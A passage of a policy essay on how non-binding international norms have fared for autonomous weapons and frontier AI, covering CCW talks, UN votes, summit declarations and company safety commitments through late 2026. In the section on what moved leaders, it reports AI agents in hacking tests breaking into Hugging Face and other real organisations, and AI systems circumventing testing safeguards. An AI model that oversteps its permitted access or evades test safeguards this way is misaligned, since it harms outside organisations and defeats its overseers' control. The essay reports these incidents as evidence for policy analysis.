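All these surveys measure potential effects, as Tingley and Tomz say of their own. Respondents answered questions immediately after reading a short account of a broken promise. Many real voters would never hear of the promise, and others would hear the government's version first or forget the matter before the next election. Unlike these respondents, the people who signed petitions against the slave trade in 1814 had chosen to act. However, many respondents may already have known about the rules they were shown, which would usually make the measured effects too small.

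Even a real change in opinion may not change policy. Chilton and Linos point out that a rise in support from 20 to 30 per cent might do little to persuade a government. A change from 36 to 65 per cent, as in the Paris experiment, is more likely to matter because it creates a majority. There is some direct evidence that politicians respond to public opinion. In experiments published in 2020, Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo found that members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use military force when told that the public favoured it.

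Leaders who don't face competitive elections may still have to satisfy a smaller group, such as senior party officials. Chilton and Linos cite research suggesting that this can restrain governments more when a ruling party checks the leader than when the government is built around one person or family. But researchers can learn little about what senior officials think by surveying the general public, and censors can keep foreign criticism from reaching the public at all.

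Rivalry is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. Students in Magdeburg could earn at most €38.50, and a free rider could not use his winnings to threaten the rest of the group. The Paris surveys included no information about whether other countries were keeping their promises. One experiment on the conduct of war, with 1,813 Americans, did include information about the other side's commitments. Arguments from the laws of war shifted opinion against the tactics by 12 points, and by 16 when respondents also learned that the other side had committed itself to the same rules. The promise of reciprocity thus added a modest 4 points, even though respondents had no reason to doubt it.

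## The record so far on autonomous weapons

States have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014, and several have been building them during that time. They have adopted a series of non-binding texts but no treaty. The talks are therefore a chance to follow an unenforced norm among armed rivals as it forms.

A drone that searches an area for tanks and dives at one it recognises, without human approval, is an autonomous weapon. Much of the recent public alarm concerns software that suggests targets for an officer to approve, which is not an autonomous weapon. Governments did not agree even on a description until 2026. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the negotiators' draft from December 2025, covers a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

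### The campaign

Human Rights Watch called for a ban in November 2012 and helped found the coalition Stop Killer Robots the following year. The coalition now has more than 300 member organisations. It lobbies diplomats in Geneva and New York, and publishes each state's position so that governments can see how many others agree with them. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a treaty.

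*Killer Robots* (Human Rights Watch, 2021) put the figure at 40 in December 2021. The two organisations may have counted differently, but support has clearly passed a third of the UN's 193 members, the point at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to start spreading quickly. Their theory also requires support from critical states, and the United States, Russia and Israel still oppose a treaty.

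The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposes binding rules on autonomous weapons in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). States would prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot predict and weapons that target people directly. They would restrict all others by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale. In October 2023, the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly called on governments to conclude a treaty by 2026.

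The ICRC's favourite precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed before armies had used the weapons widely. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because no army depended on blinding lasers in 1995, whereas autonomous weapons are already in use and several governments expect them to matter a great deal.

### Principles that everyone could accept

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the parties agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts, and that three meetings followed from 2014 to 2016. A formal group of governmental experts then took over.

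In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. The main ones are that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because nobody can hold a machine accountable, and that states should review new weapons for legality. Others concern hacking, theft by terrorists and the risk of hampering peaceful technology. The principles did not require any state to give up a weapon and left open how much control a human must have.

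At the CCW's review conference in December 2021, most states wanted to negotiate binding rules. Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing this. The United States suggested spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct, which attracted little support. Human Rights Watch opposed voluntary measures because it thought they would open the way to widespread use of autonomous weapons.

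### What the final draft lost in September 2026

In 2023 the parties asked the expert group to draw up "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair's summary appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a meeting held a week later. The elements describe the weapons, affirm that the laws of war apply, and call for control and human judgement to ensure that users comply with those laws. They also cover accountability and ways to reduce risk.

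An earlier draft had gone further, and ICRC (2026) welcomed its requirement that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, as well as its specific measures for putting human judgement into practice. According to a Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the last day revising the text. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethics, and a requirement that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report also no longer mentioned explainability, traceability, or the design and development of the weapons.

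The Post relied on three unnamed people and on documents it reviewed, and neither government commented. The transcript confirms part of the story. Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of last-minute changes proposed by "a few delegations", but did not name the delegations. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgement in practice. The United States said the group had needed more time on some topics, such as when states should review a weapon they have modified.

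The idea of predictability partly survived. The chair said the measures on risk are based on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of a weapon "can be understood". Still, the changes fit the argument of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that, without a means of enforcement, states will mostly agree to measures that require little of them. Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of control.

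### The American declaration and the REAIM summits

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and issued a revised version that November. Endorsing states agree to review military AI for legality, train the people who use it, test it, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch a system off if it behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version left this out. Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but China, Russia and India were not among them.

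The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which also produce non-binding texts.

| Summit | Governments endorsing the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

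Russia endorsed none of them. The first text was a general call to action and the later ones were more detailed, so the other great powers may have stopped endorsing them because the promises became more demanding. But the American government also changed in January 2025, and the new president might have refused the 2023 text as well. Either way, making the texts non-binding was not enough to keep these powers' support.

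### The General Assembly votes

The UN General Assembly votes on disarmament resolutions twice, in its First Committee, where every member state has a seat, and then in full session. Austria led the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023.

| Year | First Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly: for, against, abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | A report on states' views |
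| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Finish the CCW elements "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | No result found by early December | Negotiate rules |

The committee vote totals for the first two years appear in Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons* (2023) and Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the official count for the full session of 1 December 2025.

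Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that the five votes against on 29 October 2026 came from the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, and that China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining. Excélsior and several other news outlets call this a General Assembly vote, but the ICRC's statement, quoted by A News, places it in the First Committee. The full Assembly normally confirms the committee's texts some weeks later. UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* gives early December as the expected time for the Assembly to take up another of that autumn's texts.

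The number of states in favour hardly changed over the four years, even though the resolution asked for a report in 2023 and for negotiations in 2026. Keeping more than 160 votes for the stronger request was an achievement for the campaign. But the resolution lost an important supporter, the United States, which voted yes in 2023 and 2024 and no in 2025 and 2026. As with the summits, the text had become stronger and the administration had changed, and it is not possible to tell from the votes which of these explains the switch.

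A vote in favour is also weak evidence of what a state would accept in a treaty. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that include AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with Britain, France and the United States voting against. All three had declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they were unwilling to let other states word that principle for them.

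### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Khaama Press reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument and wanted to finish them within a year. The United States had suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding text. France tried to build support for a mix of binding and non-binding provisions.

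Russia was responsible for most of the open obstruction. On the first day it objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union, which forced delegates to meet informally. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that Russia later demanded changes to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. Excélsior had reported beforehand that Russia wanted to stop the EU from condemning the war in Ukraine at the conference, so some of these objections may have had little to do with the weapons. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said afterwards that the procedural disputes had also prevented any review of how states were carrying out the rest of the convention.

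The talks ended before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The parties gave the expert group two years to work out an instrument and to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Nakamitsu said the path to a binding instrument was "still open".

Campaigners were disappointed that the parties had agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead of negotiating a treaty. "Negotiate" would have implied that states were bargaining over a text they meant to adopt, while experts can elaborate a text that nobody adopts. But the word was not new, and the mandates have slowly become more specific:

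- In 2021 the parties told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to United Nations (2022).
- In 2023 they told it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", as United Nations (2025) records.
- In 2026 they told it to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument, according to press reports of the decision.

In five years the task has gone from possible measures to elements and then to a whole instrument. The parties must still decide by consensus, so any of them can block the result in 2028. Floridi would count the two-year limit as a sign that a non-binding text might lead to law, but he looks specifically for a timetable for a binding instrument, and the parties did not agree to one.

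Reports differ on who prevented a stronger mandate. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) says around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, retelling an article in The Guardian, puts most of the blame on Russia. Diplomats said the Russians had not acted in good faith, whereas the Americans had sought a compromise despite their reluctance to accept a treaty.

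The same article lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as opponents of a binding law, but also says that European and NATO countries supported a new protocol or were open to one. In the September transcript, France said that the new mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations" but that it would work towards whatever could win consensus, which is closer to compromise than to opposition. Britain avoided the question and asked for a mandate with broad support.

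China's position is harder to determine. The Guardian counted it among the states open to a protocol, but China abstained in October. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that China is deliberately ambiguous and says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are right. As long as Russia and the United States object, China can say this without having to act on it.

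### What Trump and Xi reportedly agreed

On 19 November, while delegates were arguing in Geneva, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI. Bessent added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Rediff, 2026).

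The Chinese account is narrower. Global Times (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said both countries should guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article does not mention military decisions, and it presents the point as Xi's statement, not as an agreement between the two men. The claim of a military agreement therefore rests on an American official's television interview.

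Even in Bessent's version, the promise would leave both armed forces a lot of freedom. An officer who sends out a swarm of drones is "involved" in the decision, whatever the drones do afterwards, and either side could call most attacks minor. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden made a similar statement, agreeing that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That statement was clearer because it concerned one specific act.

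The American delegation in Geneva soon cited the Shenzhen meeting, telling the conference that the two presidents had discussed the need for human control, but it still would not commit to a binding treaty. Critics can now quote Bessent's words back to Washington, as the theory of rhetorical entrapment would predict, but they have much less to quote to Beijing.

### What each text would change

The rival texts use similar words, such as "human control", for very different demands. Under the ICRC's proposal, an army could use a drone that flies over a battlefield for an hour looking for armoured vehicles, if its effects were predictable and commanders limited the area and time of its search. The proposal would ban the same drone if it were programmed to attack soldiers on foot. Under the elements of September 2026, an army could probably use both versions if it judged that it could do so within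 the laws of war.

| Text | Main demands | Likely change to current programmes |
|---|---|---|
| CCW principles, 2019 | Existing law applies, and humans remain responsible | Very little |
| US-led declaration, 2023 | Legal review, testing, training, a way to switch systems off | Little for the United States, more for states without such procedures |
| CCW elements, 2026 | Enough human judgement and control to comply with the laws of war | Little, because states would judge their own compliance |
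| ICRC proposal | No unpredictable or anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and limits on the rest | Large for any programme that targets people |
| US proposal, October 2026 | A non-binding text after five years of talks | None before about 2031 |

The 2023 declaration would change little in American practice because Pentagon policy already required most of it. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive predates the Stop Killer Robots coalition, so that phrase can't be the result of the coalition's work or of any later declaration.

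### Doctrine, procurement and the battlefield

American military plans have moved toward greater autonomy, which suggests that the declarations are not restraining the United States. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. In the new text, the Pentagon anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always "in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, because the doctrine concerns the future and the official was describing the present.

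In June 2026 Trump also ordered an update of the directive on autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon had not released the update by late September. In the autumn the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

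In Ukraine, drone operators increasingly assign a task to a group of drones instead of flying each one by hand, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. Manufacturers there expect reconnaissance drones to fly without an operator, but say a person will still decide on strikes. Stop Killer Robots says armies have already deployed autonomous weapons in the war. It is difficult to check how often these weapons attack without human approval, because the same drone can often fly in either mode and armies seldom say which mode they used.

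The best-documented uses of military AI do not involve autonomous weapons. According to The Washington Post, an Anthropic chatbot helped American forces pick almost 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. When people choose targets at that speed, they may have very little time to check each one, and a requirement for proper human review, like the one removed in September, could have made a difference.

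The declarations may still have had some effect. Armies might have gone further without them, and the Ukrainian manufacturers' assurance about strikes could reflect the norm, though it could just as easily reflect the fact that the software still makes mistakes. No government seems to have said publicly that it cancelled or redesigned a weapon because of any of these texts. Of the four possible outcomes of a declaration, only the first is easy to find, since almost every government now talks about human control.

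### A text with the powers or a treaty without them

One argument for a non-binding text is that rules on a weapon achieve little if the states that have it stay out. Japan told the September meeting that it wanted "universal" norms that could command consensus. India argued that states face different threats and warned against parallel sets of rules. The United States proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law to these weapons, which might build confidence even without a treaty. Governments can also revise a non-binding text more easily as the technology changes. If the choice is between an assurance game and a race, only a text that includes Russia, China and the United States could change what each expects of the others.

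Supporters of a treaty answer that the powers demand large concessions in exchange for taking part. In September 2026, that meant giving up the most concrete safeguards in the draft. Supporters also doubt that more discussion will help. Austria said that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle what the last one had left open, and Human Rights Watch (2026), writing with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warned that talks would keep stalling while armies deployed the weapons. The REAIM summits support their argument, since the United States and China declined to sign in 2026 even though the text was non-binding.

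Alternatively, willing states could negotiate a treaty without the others, as they did on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out in Geneva that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. Such a treaty may also affect countries that refuse to join. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them in 2016 after orders fell, although the United States had never joined the ban. Campaigners argue that stigma could also stop the production of autonomous weapons that target people.

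Opponents can point out that the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, when it thought they were needed. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. If a rival's behaviour can make states leave a treaty, it could easily keep them from joining a new one. Some treaty supporters also dislike moving the talks out of the CCW. South Africa wants a mandate to negotiate, but cautioned that splitting the talks between several forums would deepen divisions.

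The landmine evidence seems to me too strong for a treaty without the powers to be a substitute for their restraint.

It could still settle what counts as a violation, and it would bind the many states that may soon be able to buy these weapons cheaply.

The CCW itself offers a route between the two. Under Article 8 of the convention, if a majority of the parties agrees to a written proposal, the UN convenes a negotiating conference open to all states. In September, Panama suggested exploring this option. Stop Killer Robots counts 66 parties that have said they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, one more than it says are needed. But some of the 66 may have meant negotiations that include Russia and the United States. The conference might also fail to adopt a protocol, because under Article 8 states adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention, which they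 adopted by consensus in 1980.

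## The record so far on frontier AI

Private companies build most frontier AI, so a declaration about it has to influence firms as well as rival governments. States have adopted six main declarations on the subject since 2023, and nine companies also signed the latest one.

| Text | Who signed | United States | China | Most specific promise | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Support joint research on risks and meet again in 2024 | No further summit |
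| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Cooperate through state safety institutes | Institutes stop sharing results, which outsiders would see only in part |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, by a press count | No | Yes | Support a platform for AI in the public interest | The platform does not open |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first, then 91 | Yes | Yes | None | There is nothing to breach |
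| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | No | No | None, but demands for testing and shared incident reports | Companies release models without independent tests |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 governments and 9 companies | No | No | Publish non-sensitive test results in a shared repository | The repository stays empty |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

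Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the countries present affirmed that AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". They also agreed, according to a UK government press release, that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse of frontier AI or from unintended problems in controlling it. Getting both China and the United States to sign was probably the main achievement, since the declaration required very little of either.

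On the second day a smaller group made a narrower agreement to work together on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the EU and ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. China was not among them. The same ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration six months later. They also launched a network of state safety institutes, which according to the UK government would share information about models' capabilities and risks and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents".

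The summits then moved away from safety. The official statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 was the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), a declaration on sustainable and inclusive AI. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reports that China signed it while the United States and Britain did not. The two governments seem to have refused for opposite reasons. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit, whereas a British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

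The United States signed again in New Delhi a year later. According to *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS, 2026), three more governments joined within days of the first 88 endorsements. The list in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) includes Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel as well as the United States and China.

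The weak wording helps explain how they could all agree. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a short text. The signatories "take note" of a project six times, and they call themselves "committed" only to advancing their "shared aspirations". The Brussels Times reports that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected any global governance of AI at the same summit. His position did not conflict with anything his government had signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about the risks of AI, said that the commitments might not be substantial but that it mattered most that governments were making them at all. It is hard to find a commitment in the text that would support this.

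### The Call and the Paris Declaration

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call at the UN on 21 September 2026. Press reports differ on how many countries supported it. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* gives 22. The official list, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Britain, France, the United States and China were missing at the launch.

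The leaders wanted companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain "capability thresholds". Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

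These are mostly demands on people other than the signatories. Only a government can make a test mandatory, and none of the signatories committed to passing a law. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the Call does not create an agency, define the thresholds or set up a testing regime.

The Paris Declaration, which President Emmanuel Macron of France arranged seven weeks later, contains more actual promises. In the version in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agreed to the following:

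- Governments, researchers and developers would build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format.
- Developers would disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They would also have ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use.
- Governments would offer secure channels through which employees and others could report systemic risks without retaliation.

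Some of the promises have large exceptions. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that admits no outside evaluators could argue that it need not start. Macron's summary, quoted in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), leaves out these qualifications and says that everyone made commitments. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency gave no timetable or sanctions. Floridi lists four signs that a text is leading towards law. This text has some specific responsibilities and some reporting, but no review date and no schedule for a binding instrument.

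### Did promises become firmer as signatories fell?

The number of signatories rose and fell, going from 28 countries to 10, then up to 58 and more than 80, and then down to 20 and 9 within the last year. Larger groups generally promised less. New Delhi had the most endorsers and the weakest text, and the Paris Declaration has the fewest signatories and the most concrete promises.

The Bletchley summit offers the best comparison because it produced two agreements with the same date, host and subject. A group of governments that included China agreed on general principles, while a third as many, without China, agreed to cooperate on testing. This fits the argument that states avoid promises that would demand much of them, and the military AI summits showed a similar pattern.

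Another explanation is that hosts invite fewer governments when they want a stronger text. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) names eight foreign countries whose leaders took part in the November meeting, and all eight signed. The United States sent its Treasury secretary and did not sign. So most of the drop from 20 governments to 9 reflects who was invited. The missing American signature is more informative, but the United States had also refused to sign the much vaguer Paris statement of 2025, so specific wording cannot be its only objection.

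The Paris Declaration is a small example of the opposite pattern. Six governments signed an earlier version, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which listed the urgent tasks as transparency, incident reporting and risk management. By the next day Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, and the list had gained "verification". Nobody promised a procedure for verification, so adding the word required nothing of the new signatories.

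Several companies that are critical actors in Finnemore and Sikkink's terms are also missing. Of the ten companies in the Bletchley testing group, only Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed in Paris. Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

### What campaigners and insiders asked for

Scientists and AI developers have asked for much more than governments have promised. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called for an international agreement on "red lines" by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warned of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the loss of meaningful human control. Semafor described it as one of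 many appeals over several years that increasingly felt like "experts screaming into the void", and doubted that the United States or China would act.

A shorter statement the following month went further. CBS News reports that its signatories wanted to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so.

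In July 2026, a gathering of Nobel laureates and other experts adopted the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace*, which compares competition over AI with the nuclear arms race and asks governments and developers to restrain AI's "most destabilizing applications". Nearly two weeks after the laureates announced it, more than 1,300 AI developers and executives published "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

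Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing down if it became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. That is a weaker demand than a ban, but it came from people who could be expected to oppose one.

These campaigns involved different kinds of people from the petitions against the slave trade. Around a million people signed those petitions in 1814, few of whom had anything to do with the trade. The letter that seems to have attracted the most official attention in 2026 had a little over a thousand signatures, many from people who build the technology. Insiders are more credible about the risks, but a minister loses few votes by ignoring them.

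### What leaders say moved them

That summer also brought evidence that the danger was real. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

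Leaders cited both the incidents and the warnings. The Call mentions AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. DCNews reports that the Call's initiators cited the Hugging Face attack. Støre told the Norwegian press that AI companies' concerns had prompted the initiative. The President of the Republic of Finland's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also cites recent warnings by researchers and by the heads of the largest American AI companies about where their own firms were heading.

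None of this proves what caused the Call. Politicians choose which reasons to give, and quoting company executives helps make a demand on their companies look reasonable. The incidents may also have made an existing plan more urgent. ABC Color describes Macron's November meeting as a continuation of talks between leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, about a month before the July attack.

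The leaders also took up only part of what the insiders wanted. They called for testing, reporting and perhaps an institution, but not for slower research. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, was pleased but impatient. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination and asked for practical solutions. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, responded to the Call by demanding immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones.

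Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, makes a version of the displacement argument in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He says a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. The EU and the United States could already apply European AI law and laws against hacking, and he thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end irresponsible behaviour. His argument is strongest on hacking, where laws exist and the harm has happened, and weaker on risks from models that no law yet covers. The Call also does not prevent governments from prosecuting anyone.

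WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the Call and repeated its proposal for an institution able to verify compliance. Støre hoped that the G7, and the G20 under Britain's presidency in 2027, would take up the issue, because both groups are smaller and more focused than the UN. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since said he intends to put AI near the top of the G20's agenda. That would bring the Call to a group that includes the United States and China.

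### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have dealt with frontier AI mostly between themselves. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. On the day of the announcement, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said the United States led China by a year or more and that he did not want to open up the technology to a country that was behind.

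VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported on 16 November that the channel was not yet operational and that communication still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the two sides would use the talks in Shenzhen that week to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow began operating ten weeks after the two governments signed the agreement in June 1963, so a delay of seven weeks is not by itself a sign of failure. But the two governments had already settled where the terminals would be and which cables and languages to use. The announcement of the AI channel left open what counts as an incident, who would call whom and how soon.

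Both countries have fairly good reason to want such a channel, because neither gains if the other mistakes an AI accident for an attack. But a warning may also reveal a weakness or a secret programme, and a government that values its lead as much as Trump's does may prefer to stay silent. A test message, or a report of an incident that the other side could not have discovered itself, would be much better evidence that the channel works than another announcement.

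American reluctance to sign declarations depends on the subject. On 15 November, six days after the Paris meeting, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The signatories promised to work together against theft and smuggling of the technology, a commitment that mostly restricts what others can do. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

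### How companies have scored on their promises

Outsiders have checked company promises more carefully than government promises. In July 2023, seven American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, including testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Nine more companies joined later. In a 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani divided the commitments into smaller items, looked for public evidence on each, and gave every company a percentage score.

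OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

The scores depend on what companies have made public, and a firm with excellent security has some reason not to describe it, so a zero does not mean that a company's security was bad. The method works well for promises that are about disclosure, such as reporting a model's limitations. The study also measures whether companies did what they promised, not whether the promises changed their behavior. OpenAI had already brought in outside testers for GPT-4 and published an account of the results in March 2023, four months before it made any promises to the White House, so some of its points are for things it was doing anyway.

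The companies' promises at Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen firms, and eventually twenty, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Each framework would define the point at which a model's risks became intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

METR counted twelve companies that had published such a policy by March 2025, about a month after the deadline. That is 60 per cent if all twenty are the right comparison. The result is respectable for a promise without penalties, although several of the twelve, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a policy before the Seoul summit.

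The quality of the frameworks was much lower. In 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the twelve against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 52 per cent. Most frameworks did not quantify acceptable risk or specify clearly when development would stop.

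This is a stricter test than whether companies kept their word, since none had promised to match the nuclear industry. But the missing stopping points matter on either standard, because they were part of the Seoul promise, and a company that hasn't defined an intolerable risk has no set point at which it must stop.

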